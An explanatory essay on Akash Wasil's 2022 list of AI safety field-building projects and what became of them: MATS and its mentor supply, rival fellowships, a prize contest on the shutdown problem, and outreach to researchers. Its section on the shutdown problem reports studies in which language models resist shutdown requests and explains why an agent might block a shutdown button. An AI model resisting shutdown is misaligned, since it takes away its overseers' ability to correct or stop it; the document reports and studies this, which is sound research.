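# Akash Wasil's "AI Safety Field-Building Projects I'd Like to See": the 2022 proposals and what became of them

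## What the post proposed in 2022, and on what assumptions

AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, including causing human extinction. A large part of it is AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. AI safety field-building means recruiting, training or supporting people who work on AI safety, rather than doing the research itself. People who run fellowships or offices for young researchers are field-builders. Much of the early money and staff came from effective altruism (EA), the movement that tries to do the most good with given resources.

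On 11 September 2022, Akash Wasil listed eleven field-building projects in *AI Safety field-building projects I'd like to see*. He posted it under the name Akash on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI where many alignment researchers publish early ideas, and on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site. He had come to AI safety from a PhD program in clinical psychology at the University of Pennsylvania. According to his Lawfare author page, his research there dealt with new uses of technology in mental health care, and he is a senior research associate at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, where he works on AI and national security.

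### The template, and two pictures of who is missing

Wasil described each of his eight main projects in roughly the same format, covering its purpose, how it reduces P(doom), an imaginary example, and the skills it needs. P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that advanced AI causes a catastrophe such as human extinction, so in that part he had to explain why the project was worth doing.

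The first entry is a global talent search, meant to raise awareness of AI safety around the world and so find highly talented researchers. Wasil imagined a cross between the Atlas Fellowship (scholarships and a summer program for gifted high-school students), the Center for Applied Rationality as it used to be (workshops on clear thinking) and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (one of the oldest alignment organizations). It would run contests, workshops and research fellowships. The skills its organizers would need include a good grasp of AI safety, a reliable way to judge who is promising, and a sense of what can go wrong when advertising widely. Wasil added that he and Olivia Jimenez, who also gave feedback on the post, were thinking of doing this project themselves.

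Wasil gave two possible answers for how the search would reduce P(doom), and did not say which he believed. There may be people as promising as Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, or Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who have never heard of alignment or don't know how to get involved. Or the field may need a thousand full-time researchers who are one to three tiers below that. He wrote that a separate program could look for the thousand, which seems right, because the two searches would have little in common. A search for a handful of exceptional people can spend a great deal on each candidate, and its worst mistake is to overlook one. A program that wants a thousand good researchers can miss many of them and still succeed, but it then has to train, supervise and pay the ones it finds.

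Wasil was just as tentative elsewhere in the post. Seven of the eight main entries include a line on P(doom), and he qualified the reasoning in all seven with "maybe". The entry on research infrastructure has no such line. He did not estimate how much any project would lower the risk, or rank the eight projects. The entries are best read as hypotheses about where talent or support is being lost, each with a sketch of an organization that would test it.

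### The other ten projects

Like the talent search, four more of the main projects look for people outside the field. The most delicate is targeted outreach to experienced researchers in universities and industry. Their published work in mathematics, decision theory, computer science or philosophy already shows their ability, so finding them doesn't require a contest. Wasil imagined an organization that systematically reads the research in relevant fields, picks out promising authors and designs an approach to each group. He thought that the Center for AI Safety, a research and field-building nonprofit, and the new AI Safety Field Building Hub might already do some of this. He told anyone considering this work to talk to community-builders and safety researchers first. Vael Gates, who was hiring for the Hub, seconded the warning in a LessWrong comment, saying that most people would be a poor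 fit for the job because established researchers have status hierarchies and a culture that newcomers don't see at first.

Wasil proposed that a Mandarin-speaking group modeled on a think tank first study the Chinese AI scene and whether outreach there made sense, and perhaps run small pilots. He reasoned that China, as one of the leading countries in AI, plausibly had many people who could contribute to safety research. He had heard that EA leaders neglected China because they did not understand it and could not tell a good outreach strategy from a bad one.

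Wasil proposed identifying subproblems of alignment and advertising contests with prizes for solving them. His two models were eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) and the shutdown problem. ELK is the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even where people cannot check the answer, and the shutdown problem is the problem of building a capable system that will let people turn it off. Outsiders might solve such a subproblem, and even if nobody did, the contest might still get clever people interested in the risk from AI. Wasil soon tried the idea himself, running a prize contest with the shutdown problem as one of its subjects.

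The last outward-looking project was writing for broad audiences. Wasil thought that few introductory texts explained clearly why AI safety matters. His ideal was a book or blog as rigorous as the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, as popular as the bestselling work of William MacAskill (a founder of effective altruism), as clear as the grantmaker Holden Karnofsky's blog *Cold Takes*, and as blunt about extinction as Yudkowsky. He guessed that writing talent mattered more than expertise, because a gifted writer could get the content right by working closely with researchers.

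Three projects are for people who are already interested and need a push. The training program would give junior alignment researchers mentorship and internships. Wasil wanted a larger version of MATS (then called SERI MATS), a research fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced AI safety researchers, that put more effort into helping people form their own views and a taste for good research questions. He also wanted other programs to compete with it, which drew an objection about the supply of mentors.

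Wasil called scouting within effective altruism "superconnecting". A few well-connected people would go to conferences and retreats, find those who had never had the encouragement or money to do research or start something, and fund them or help them apply for funds. The third project, an "EA Academy", came from a shorter list of ideas that excited him less. It would teach promising young members of the movement AI safety, management and community-building so that they could become generalists, who mainly run programs, organizations or operations rather than do research. Under Wasil's copy of the post on the EA Forum, one commenter wondered why a future technical researcher would need to be good at management. Another replied that anyone who wants AI to go well, whatever their role, first has to understand AI safety in some detail, which seemed to be the assumption behind the idea.

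The remaining three proposals would support people already working on AI safety. Under research infrastructure, Wasil imagined something like Bell Labs, AT&T's former research laboratory, run by a bigger version of Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind LessWrong. It would run workshops for alignment researchers, or speed up their work with newsletters, podcasts and public debates. He was considering starting a podcast or newsletter himself.

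One of Wasil's three lesser ideas was an organization that would train people in operations, because he thought many projects were short of operations capacity. He complained that people associate operations with cleaning and catering. He thought the scarce skill was understanding an organization's mission well enough to know which task comes first.

The last idea was an "amplification" organization that would find therapists, nutritionists, assistants and even friends for the most important people in the field. Wasil wanted it to give Yudkowsky two more productive hours a week, or make Christiano between 1.01 and 1.5 times as effective. The commenter on the EA Forum who had asked about management thought a full-time executive assistant would save Christiano more time than an organization that could not work with him as closely. This seems right, at least for a handful of people.

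### The caveats and the premise

Wasil put his caveats before the list. He thought the projects could lower the risk if they were "executed extremely well by an unusually well-qualified person/team". He warned that some could make matters worse, for example by putting established researchers off AI safety. He urged people to consult experienced researchers and community-builders before doing a big version of any project, so that they would at least know what those people believed, even if they ended up disagreeing.

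At the same time, Wasil thought that one to three people with the right skills and mentorship could probably test an idea in a few weeks and have something ambitious going within a few months. An "organization" in his sense did not require ten people working for years. He noted that the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker within effective altruism, would pay people just to explore a career or test a hunch. He also invited readers to contact him, and six days later he published a separate post inviting applications for mentorship in field-building.

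Wasil can set a high bar for doing a project and a low bar for trying it, as long as the trial takes little effort and does little harm if it fails, because a short trial is a decent way to find out whether you are the unusual person the project needs. This reasoning suits a newsletter or a training workshop much better than outreach to senior researchers, who may never read a second email if the first is clumsy. That is presumably why Wasil gave his strongest warning about outreach.

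Wasil based the whole list on the assumption that AI safety is extremely important and that getting talented people into technical research is among the best ways to make progress on it. He stated this assumption but did not defend it. He thought that if he was wrong, it was because he undervalued non-technical work that could buy time, such as AI governance or outreach to the leaders of AI companies. Buying time means delaying dangerous AI or making AI companies more cautious, so that safety research has longer to succeed. He planned to think about this over the following weeks, and within about two months he had revised his view.

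Only some of the proposals depend on the premise that the field lacks technical researchers. The talent search, the training program, research infrastructure and outreach to experienced researchers are all meant to produce or support such researchers, so someone who doubts the premise has much less reason to fund them. The operations organization, the EA Academy and the popular writing would be about as useful to a campaign for regulation as to a laboratory.

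### Start something new or join what exists

In the liveliest objection on LessWrong, a commenter accepted the ideas but questioned whether new people should start them. The commenter wrote that people who were at least decently competent were already trying almost all of them, so most readers would probably do more good by joining an existing effort. In the commenter's view, founding a new one would add much only if the founder was at about the 99.5th percentile or above in the required skills. The commenter allowed two exceptions, problems with too few people working on them and tedious work that nobody else wants, but thought both were rarer under the funding conditions of the time.

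A reader on the EA Forum made the same complaint and named existing efforts. Gates already focused on outreach to researchers. In China, Concordia was recruiting science students and AI graduate students to work on safety, while another group, Tianxia, was building the wider community. The reader asked why not help these groups grow.

Wasil disagreed in part. He replied that people see one or two projects in an area and assume it is covered, and that they generally overrate existing organizations. His rule of thumb, which he offered as intuition without examples, was that if three to seven teams focus on a problem, zero to two will succeed. He conceded that some organizations are worth joining, and that much of the value comes from people at the very top of the skill range. But he thought such people often fail to recognize themselves because they picture a superhero with a long record, so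 he wanted more of them to test their abilities. His point fits fairly well with a comment in the same thread, whose writer was excited about the global talent search and was already doing local field-building, but did not feel qualified to take the search on.

At the middle of both ranges in the rule of thumb, one team in five succeeds. If each team's chances are independent of the others', the chance that all five fail is about one in three (0.8 to the fifth power), compared with four in five for a single team. The field therefore gains a lot from the second, third and fourth attempts, and "somebody is already on it" is a poor reason to stay away. But a new team would still fail four times out of five, and the rule doesn't help a particular reader decide whether to found a fifth team or improve one of the existing four, which was the commenter's question. The independence assumption is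 also doubtful, because teams that draw on the same few advisers and funders are likely to run into trouble together.

When Wasil published his post in September 2022, money for this kind of work was unusually easy to get, in good part because of the FTX Future Fund. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its founder Sam Bankman-Fried had launched this philanthropic fund that February, with AI safety among its main causes. Wasil had used its regranting program, which gave individuals budgets from which to recommend grants, as one of his models for superconnecting. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, two months after his post and just after the fund's staff had resigned. On 12 November Gates updated *Announcing the AI Safety Field Building Hub* (2022), the post that had advertised the Hub's jobs, saying that hiring had stopped "due to the new funding situation". Gates did not mention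 FTX, but given the date, its collapse was almost certainly the cause.

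## Training programs and the shortage of mentors

A reader objected to Wasil's proposal for a training program, citing a conversation with a MATS organizer at an effective altruism conference in San Francisco. The reader had asked whether there could be other versions of MATS, such as a competitor at MIT. The organizer replied that only one of the two could survive, because only about 15 people were capable of this kind of mentoring. The reader concluded that programs like MATS were short of mentors, and that more field-builders wouldn't help. If so, a rival program would mostly take mentors away from MATS.

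Wasil agreed that the mentor shortage was important and gave four replies. First, he pointed out that some styles of training need fewer mentors than MATS's apprenticeships do, such as Refine, an incubator for people developing their own research agendas. Second, he doubted that any single program could reach everyone able to mentor. He thought many researchers of medium experience could already take somebody on, much as experienced graduate students supervise undergraduates. Third, new programs could serve different audiences, as PIBBSS (which brings in people who study intelligent behavior in nature and society) and the Philosophy Fellowship did. Fourth, and more tentatively, he thought competition was desirable. He would not have been surprised if the field's leading program in five years was a completely different one, or an extremely different version of MATS.

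Only the reply about medium experience directly challenges the number 15. A program for philosophers still needs someone to supervise them, although the organizer may not have had that person in mind.

The figure of 15 is also weaker evidence than the organizer thought. In summer 2022 MATS had 31 fellows and seven mentors, or about 4.4 fellows per mentor. MATS and a second program of that size at MIT would have needed 14 mentors, so 15 people were just enough, but only if nearly all of them agreed to supervise four or five newcomers at once.

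### How MATS works

Applicants to MATS start the process months before the program begins. For the cohort that begins in January 2027, MATS first asked for a person's background, some short written answers, two references and a 20-minute reasoning test. Applicants choose one or more of seven tracks, such as empirical research, theory, or policy and governance. Those who pass apply to streams within a track, and each stream has its own research agenda and one or more mentors. In the empirical track, they must first pass tests of technical skill and of taste in research questions, including a coding test that takes three to five hours.

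Mentors then read the applications to their own streams, often interview applicants or set them a trial task, and rank those they want. MATS combines these with the applicants' own rankings to decide who gets an offer.

The main phase of MATS is 10 to 12 weeks of full-time research, mostly in Berkeley, with a smaller group in London. MATS says fellows can expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, and some get two or three. MATS research managers also meet most fellows and mentors every week to track progress and help with stalled projects. In one stream shared by many mentors, dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and other organizations pitch projects at the start. Fellows try some out for about a week before stating their preferences, and whoever pitched a project normally supervises it.

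Fellows usually write a research plan midway and present their work at a symposium at the end. They can then apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, and in recent cohorts about 80% of those who applied got one. Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, said in a January 2026 interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, that about 75% of all fellows go on to the extension. Most fellows therefore spend closer to nine months in MATS than three.

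MATS grew, as Wasil had wanted. As for helping people form their own views, Kidd told the podcast that MATS puts little weight on broad knowledge of the field when selecting fellows, mostly because mentors don't necessarily ask for it. He thought this might be a weakness if MATS did not then help fellows gain that knowledge. MATS still runs seminars and workshops, but its discussion groups now meet only occasionally.

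### Did MATS run out of mentors?

MATS grew quickly after 2022. Its summer 2025 cohort had 98 fellows and 57 mentors, and it planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors in summer 2026. The last column below shows how many fellows 15 mentors could take at each cohort's ratio of fellows to mentors.

| Cohort | Fellows | Mentors | Fellows per mentor | Fellows for 15 mentors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 31 | 7 | 4.4 | 66 |
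| Winter 2024–25 | 77 | 38 | 2.0 | 30 |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | 1.7 | 26 |
| Summer 2026 (planned) | 120 | 100 | 1.2 | 18 |

At the summer 2025 ratio of 1.7 fellows per mentor, 15 mentors could have taken about 26 fellows, roughly a quarter of the number MATS had. But the ratio fell by more than two-thirds in four years, so it can't be a fixed limit on how many fellows a mentor can take. Co-mentoring probably explains part of the fall, because when two researchers share a project, MATS gains a mentor without gaining room for another fellow. The 100 mentors of 2026 may therefore not be equivalent to 100 separate supervisors.

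The number of people who offered to mentor is better evidence. For the winter 2024–25 cohort, 87 would-be mentors asked for a total of 223 fellows, while MATS had planned for 80. Twelve advisers from research nonprofits, AI companies, think tanks and grantmakers scored the would-be mentors from 1 to 10. MATS generally accepted those who averaged 7 or more, plus some between 5 and 7 to keep a mix of research. It chose these cut-offs partly to fit the number of places, so it may well have turned away people who could have mentored. Still, the surplus was smaller than the number of requests suggests. Some mentors took fewer fellows than MATS had offered them, and MATS filled only 77 places even after drawing on its waiting list.

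Some of these mentors were not the kind the organizer had in mind in 2022. After the winter 2023–24 program, MATS planned to support mentors in AI governance and to rely less on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models. But only six of the 38 mentors in winter 2024–25 were in the governance track, and the other 32 were about twice the number of people who could supposedly mentor at all. Later totals are harder to compare, especially since MATS added tracks in biosecurity and in founding and field-building in autumn 2026.

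The organizer may still have been right about the shortage of mentors in September 2022, because the field grew over the next two years and MATS trained some of the field's new senior people. Marius Hobbhahn, who went through MATS and leads Apollo Research, was one of the advisers who chose the program's mentors for winter 2024–25. But the organizer was wrong to predict that a second program could not survive and to treat the supply of mentors as more or less fixed. Wasil's guess about people of medium experience looks good in hindsight.

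### Mentors and supervisors

The shortage persisted, however. In late 2025 John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders across the field. He concluded that technical organizations had money and plenty of talented junior applicants but too few senior people to supervise them. The quality of supervision drops when a senior researcher takes on too many juniors. Organizations therefore hire people who need almost no supervision, and they rely heavily on references from colleagues they trust, because a bad hire would take up scarce time.

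Teichman described his report as a synthesis of impressions rather than a quantitative study, and MATS picked the organizations. MATS also has an interest in the conclusion, since it raises money to develop researchers. Supervision was not the only obstacle, because some larger organizations had room for more people but could not get the headcount approved. Even so, Kidd gave a similar account in his interview. He said the main question for a fast-growing organization is whether a candidate is good enough to justify the extra management, and he believed one person on Anthropic's alignment science team had 18 direct reports.

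There can be a queue of mentors and a shortage of supervisors at the same time because the jobs are different. A MATS mentor can get by with an hour or so a week for one summer. MATS pays the fellow and supplies a research manager, while the mentor gets help with a project and time to assess a possible hire. A supervisor inside an organization is responsible indefinitely for the work of someone on its payroll. A researcher could therefore sensibly volunteer to mentor someone and still refuse to hire them.

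In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd estimated that applications from mentors were growing 2.2-fold a year, while the number of researchers working in the field was growing 1.25-fold. In the January interview he put the growth in mentor applications at about 1.5-fold, so the figures are rough, but by either estimate mentor applications were growing faster than the number of researchers. The reader who objected in 2022 was right that experienced people limit the field's growth, but by 2025 the tightest limit seems to have come after the fellowship, when fellows looked for work.

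AI may worsen the shortage of mentors. Teichman's interviewees said that senior engineers get much more out of AI coding tools than juniors, who often accept bad code without noticing. The interviewees also expected demand for junior people who mainly carry out technical work to fall within two to five years.

### What happened to the alumni

MATS reports that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security, but does not explain on its website how it calculated that figure. In an earlier announcement, made when it had trained 446 fellows, MATS put the share at about 80% and said around 10% had co-founded AI safety startups.

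A 2024 survey by MATS is better documented. Of the alumni of its first four programs, 72 (46%) responded, and 78% of respondents described their work as alignment research. That includes the 29% who were working independently, which is often less secure than a job. If none of the nonrespondents were doing alignment research, the true share would be about 36%, and if all of them were, it would be about 90%. The true share is presumably well inside that range, but 78% may be too high, because people with good news are usually more willing to fill in a survey.

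Even a perfect count would not show what MATS caused, because the program is so selective. Kidd said that for the most recent cohort, MATS had accepted 4% or 5% of the people who filled in the first form and around 7% of those who finished applying. *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis, gives about 2,200 applicants and 120 offers for summer 2026, or 5.5%. This source needs some care because it is not on MATS's own website and its technical notes look machine-generated. But its number of offers matches the cohort size that MATS announced, and its acceptance rate is close to Kidd's, so the rough proportion is probably right. According to a companion page, 123 alumni answered a voluntary survey in 2025, and the respondents were strongly skewed toward the successful and engaged. It is unclear whether MATS used that survey for its 75% figure.

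Applicants with earlier research experience do much better in this process, and about 15% of fellows have a PhD when they arrive. Many fellows would have found work in AI safety without MATS.

Alumni thought the program had made a difference. In the 2024 survey, 78% said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without it, though "possibly" is a weak claim. One respondent wrote that Apollo Research would not exist without MATS. According to the answer about Timaeus, another research organization, something like its agenda would probably have appeared anyway, but more than a year later. A few respondents reported harm, including one who came away feeling out of place in the AI safety community and became less involved. Comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place would show the program's effect much better than any of these answers.

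The shortage of supervisors also limits hiring. If an organization can supervise only two new people this year, a MATS reference may determine which two it hires without changing the number. Some of the 75% would then hold jobs that equally committed people would otherwise have filled. MATS might still help organizations choose better, and better-prepared hires need less supervision. Alumni who start organizations are the clearest exception, because they create positions. The few who become supervisors do the most to relieve the shortage.

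### The rivals that appeared

MATS now competes with several other fellowships. Constellation, a research center in Berkeley, runs the five-month *Astra Fellowship*. Its first cohort produced the team behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress. Anthropic has taken more than 200 people into its four-month fellowship since early 2025, and over 35% of past fellows joined the company to work on safety. OpenAI (2026) announced a pilot safety fellowship in April.

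Smaller programs include Pivotal, with 129 alumni over seven cohorts and an acceptance rate of around 3%, and LASR Labs, whose supervisors tend to come from Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute, Apollo and British universities. The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI) has offered up to 15 places in Harvard Square, two subway stops from MIT, which nearly makes it the competitor that the organizer had ruled out.

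*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Zurek, 2026), a review of published work on hiring in the field, expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish technical research fellowships in 2026. According to Weronika Zurek's unpublished research, many programs accept under 3% of applicants, and she noted that many also take fewer people than they have room for. These unfilled places are hard to reconcile with the idea that a lack of mentors keeps the programs small. She too found a shortage of senior researchers who could mentor juniors, but it appeared once the fellows looked for jobs.

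The programs compete only mildly for mentors. They draw on some of the same people, as the organizer feared, but have survived. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, for example, mentors for Astra and has also pitched projects to MATS fellows. The Anthropic and OpenAI researchers on Astra's list take part through their own companies' fellowships, which Constellation helps to run. The companies also bring in staff who might never have mentored for an outside program, which fits Wasil's view that no single program could reach everyone.

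Wasil's post probably had little to do with these programs. MATS began with a pilot in the winter of 2021–22, months before he wrote the post. Anthropic and OpenAI did not mention him in their announcements, and both companies had an obvious interest in training people they might hire.

### The talent search, research spaces and superconnecting

It is unclear whether Wasil and Olivia Jimenez ever started the global talent search they were considering, and no direct successor is documented. Fellowships do some of what the search was meant to do. MATS accepts people from any country and helps those coming to the United States with visas, but it has mostly relied on applicants finding it, and Kidd said in January 2026 that it had only just begun to advertise. A reader of Zurek's review complained of a gap close to the one Wasil wanted the search to fill, saying that most fellowships and jobs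 are still in the United States and Europe, especially Britain, and that the few open to applicants worldwide are for technical people.

Shared research space did much better. Wasil had named Constellation as a group that might grow into his version of Bell Labs, and its Berkeley center now has more than 300 visitors a week, with shared meals, seminars and workshops. Constellation also runs programs for visiting fellows and new organizations. Kidd lists several other hubs, including LISA in London and FAR Labs. These hubs bring together researchers from many employers, so they lack Bell Labs' single management and budget, but they provide the daily contact Wasil wanted. Kidd also credits a workshop that Lightcone held in the winter of 2021–22 with giving him the connections he needed to expand MATS. This supports Wasil's belief in such events, although the workshop took place before his post.

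It is also unclear what came of the podcast or newsletter he was thinking of starting.

In a comment on Wasil's post, someone involved in Ithaka Berlin, a co-living project, wrote that most of its expected impact would come from superconnecting, and invited others to help build versions without the shared housing. It is not clear whether anyone did. The FTX regranting program that Wasil had used as a model ended when FTX collapsed.

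Incubators took over part of the superconnector idea. Catalyze helps founders start AI safety organizations, and its *Introducing 11 new AI safety organizations* presents one batch. Seldon Lab, Halcyon Futures and Constellation do similar work. But superconnectors were meant for people with no backing yet. Zurek points out that incubators and funders usually want founders with some credibility, which founders normally get through the same selective research programs. People whom those programs have overlooked will therefore have trouble getting into an incubator too.

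## A prize contest and outreach to people outside the field

Fellowships and incubators mostly help people who already know about AI safety and apply, but Wasil also wanted to reach people who had never considered working on it. In November 2022, two months after his post, he and Olivia Jimenez launched AI Alignment Awards, a pair of contests that followed his proposal closely. One was about the shutdown problem, which he had used as an example in the post. No other project is linked so directly to the list, although he may already have had the contest in mind when he wrote the post.

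### How the contest worked and who won

The first contest was about goal misgeneralization, in which a trained system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. In a well-known example, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ran skillfully past it to the end, because it had learned to go right rather than get the coin. The second contest was about the shutdown problem, which is hard because a system can rarely achieve its goal once it is turned off.

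Entrants submitted up to 500 words. Wasil told a critic that this was often only a first step, and that the organizers would ask promising entrants for something longer, so that people got feedback before spending weeks on proofs or experiments. The judges were Langosco, Richard Ngo of OpenAI, and the alignment researchers Nate Soares and John Wentworth. Students would screen entries if there were many.

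Wasil and Jimenez wanted to find people who could become good safety researchers, to raise awareness of the two problems, and to make progress on them. They said their "main target audience" was people who had never done alignment research.

In July 2023 AI Alignment Awards announced seven final prizes, chosen from 118 entries. The prizes ranged from $5,000 to $16,000 and totaled $61,000. It also gave $1,000 each to several honorable mentions (the organizers counted five but listed six, one of them anonymous). The advertisements had offered up to $100,000, but the organizers had warned from the start that most prizes would be between $1,000 and $20,000. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work that has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving, supported the shutdown contest with $75,000.

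The number of entries was good for a technical subject. Mowshowitz and Slepnev reported in *Announcement* that a round of an earlier alignment prize, in the second half of 2018, received only 10 entries. The judges were more reserved about the content. Wentworth praised Thane Ruthenis's understanding of goal misgeneralization but did not find the proposal especially promising, and he saw little technical development in Paul de Font-Reaulx's entry.

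The organizers did not report how many winners were new to the field, which is a serious omission given their main aim. One winning entry clearly came from insiders. Ethan Perez, who led its team of four, was an adviser to the contest, so the organizers split the money among his three teammates. De Font-Reaulx may have been fairly new, since he wrote that he still hoped to connect his ideas with existing alignment research. For most of the other winners, the published results don't show whether they were new to the field.

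### What came of the winning idea

The largest prize went to Elliott Thornley, a philosopher then at Oxford. He wanted an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proved two theorems about why this combination is difficult. Suppose an agent can block the button, leave it alone or press it. If the agent prefers what it expects to happen when it stays on, it will block the button, and if it prefers what it expects after a shutdown, it will press it. It is sure to leave the button alone only if it values the two outcomes exactly equally, and then the slightest improvement to either outcome would lead it to block or press the button.

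The theorems assume, among other things, that the agent's preferences are complete, which roughly means that a small improvement can always break a tie. Thornley proposed building agents that violate this assumption. Thornley explains the idea with ice cream in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025). You might have no preference between pistachio and mint, prefer mint with chocolate chips to plain mint, and still have no preference between pistachio and mint with chips.

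Thornley's agent would prefer some lives to others of the same length, which gives it a reason to do its work well. But it would have no preference between lives of different lengths, however much better one of them was. He calls this condition POST, for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories". He argues that such an agent would not give up anything to change when it shuts down, even if it had a bad goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible.

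To train this, researchers put an agent through the same situation many times and reduce its reward whenever it picks a length it has picked before. The agent can't remember its earlier choices, so it can't deliberately alternate between lengths. Its best policy is to pick a length at random and then do as well as possible within it.

Thornley kept working on the problem after the contest. He presented a simple theorem about it in a November 2023 talk, *The Shutdown Problem*, and proved three theorems in a paper for *Philosophical Studies*, *The shutdown problem* (2024). In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, Thornley et al. (2025) found that the training worked on simple agents moving around a grid. In April 2026, Thornley and five co-authors extended it to language models in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland et al., 2026). They later discovered that the order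 of the answer options had partly caused their results, and reran the experiments with larger models.

The revised version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, from October 2026, covers four fairly small open-weight models. In one test question, a model has to summarize a legal case. It has a 65% chance of shutting down early and scoring 3, and a 35% chance of shutting down late and scoring 9. The model can change these chances to 25% and 75%, but doing so lowers its score by two points in either case. The change raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5. A neutral agent would still refuse it, because its score would be lower whether the shutdown came early or late.

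Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, Thornley's method lowered the share of answers in which the model gave something up to influence shutdown by 5 to 20 percentage points. On questions where doing so brought only a small benefit, the drop was 17 to 27 points. This is encouraging, but the models were answering multiple-choice questions about an imaginary shutdown, and the training did not reliably remove the behavior.

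Maximilian Snyder, who won $11,000 in the same contest, had proved that neutrality about shutdown always has a drawback. The hypothetical options below show why.

| Option | Chance of shutdown | Score if shut down | Score if not | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1 | 11 | 2 |
| B | 10% | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| C | 10% | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| D | 90% | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A neutral agent should prefer A to B, because A scores one point more whether or not the shutdown happens, and it should prefer C to D for the same reason. But B and C have the same chance of shutdown and B has the higher expected score, so a competent agent should prefer B to C and, by the same reasoning, D to A. These four preferences form a circle, so no agent can sensibly have all of them. An agent that is neutral in Thornley's sense must therefore accept a lower expected score in some cases, even when its choice doesn't affect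 the chance of shutdown.

Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that technical solutions to the shutdown problem greatly reduce performance. He leaves open whether the loss is worth accepting. That depends partly on how much AI systems would resist shutdown, and he thinks the existing arguments that dangerous AI would be hard to shut down need substantial further assumptions and evidence. All the language models trained with Thornley's method scored at least 0.99 out of 1 for usefulness, but this doesn't show that the loss is small, because the measure only covers how well a model does within whatever length it picks. Thornley and his co-authors acknowledge that the expected score would be closer to the usual meaning of usefulness.

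Current AI agents sometimes resist shutdown. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into recorded work sessions of seven models, and no model complied in every scenario. The resistance rate reached 11.7% for one open-weight model on one set of tasks. Thornley is a co-author, and the first author, Param Biyani, was at MATS.

A $16,000 prize went to Thornley, who spent the next three years on the problem and drew in several collaborators. This is about as good an outcome as Wasil could have expected from one entry, though well short of his hope that an outsider might solve a subproblem. It is unclear whether the contest prompted this work or rewarded work Thornley would have done anyway, since his entry already contained the theorems, the proposed solution and a training method, and he wrote that he intended to continue.

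### Paying for finished work

The Corrigibility Research Fund, which Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute set up in 2026, also offers prizes, but researchers don't have to enter because Harms looks for good work himself. Corrigibility is an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or turn it off, so the shutdown problem is one part of it. The fund planned to spend at least $200,000 in its first year, about half of it on prizes for excellent research from that year. Harms planned to award $40,000 in prizes at the end of September, but it is unclear whether he has. A larger round is due in mid-December.

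Judging finished work is easier than judging a 500-word idea, and the fund pays nothing for proposals that produce no results. But people have to do the research before they know whether anyone will pay for it, which suits those with a salary better than newcomers. The other half of the money goes to grants, which makes up for this.

In its first grant round, the Corrigibility Research Fund received over 100 applications asking for about $2.5 million, and awarded $132,000 to eight of them. At least four grants went to people who were new to the field or just moving into it, including a graduate student, a robotics founder and a palliative care physician. Harms explained how much experience each person had and why he chose them, which makes it much easier to check whether the fund is bringing in outsiders than it was for the 2022 contest. He also talked with applicants and helped several improve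 their proposals, which was only practical because one person ran the whole round.

### Reaching experienced researchers

The 2022 contest looked less attractive to people with established careers. On LessWrong, a commenter named Jan wrote that the four judges seemed to have just one first-author paper between them at a top machine-learning conference. Jan expected outsiders to conclude that the alignment community had hundreds of thousands of dollars but couldn't find one senior machine-learning researcher who took it seriously. Sam Bowman, who was helping with another AI safety prize, agreed. He thought the judging would probably be fair, but that large sums, subjective criteria and a panel from a small community would look "pretty fishy" to established researchers.

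Wasil replied that he and Jimenez had chosen the judges because few other people had thought hard about these two problems. He added that the contest wasn't mainly for established researchers, and that several machine-learning people had seen the plans without calling them extremely weird. Jan was not persuaded and guessed that more than 60% of the people in Jan's lab would react badly if they saw who the judges were.

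Wasil's reply is reasonable for a contest aimed at newcomers, and Jan had acknowledged that the objection might not apply if machine-learning researchers weren't the audience. But newcomers often ask a supervisor whether something is worth their time, so established researchers' opinions still matter. They did distrust the field. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes academics who say their colleagues saw the field as fringe until quite recently, and it links the distrust to the field's habit of publishing and funding research through its own channels.

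Gates had already tried a more personal approach in February and March 2022, about six months before Wasil's post, by interviewing 97 AI researchers, most of whom had papers at leading conferences. Gates asked for their views on the future of AI and presented the main arguments about its risks. That July, Gates followed up with 86 of them and got 82 replies. Of these, 42 (51%) reported a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) had taken some new action in their work because of the interview.

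The high response rate makes the follow-up unusually good evidence for this kind of work. But Gates asked only whether there was a lasting effect, so a researcher who became more skeptical could also have answered yes. The drop from 51% to 15% shows how much harder it is to change what people do than what they think. The researchers who were open to alignment work mostly said they needed to learn more first, or wanted a specific research question or some incentive. Contests with well-defined problems could help meet those needs.

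Gates then founded the AI Safety Field Building Hub, which tried a cheaper method with 28 researchers. In a pilot survey that took about five hours, they read or watched introductions to AI safety and answered questions about them. They preferred technical pieces by machine-learning researchers, including one by Bowman, to more philosophical ones popular in effective altruism. Afterward, eight of the 28 seemed fairly or very interested in alignment, and two seemed actively aggravated. Gates thought this ratio was not good enough to justify expanding the survey. Two researchers are a small sample, but their reactions show that the downside risk Wasil warned about was real.

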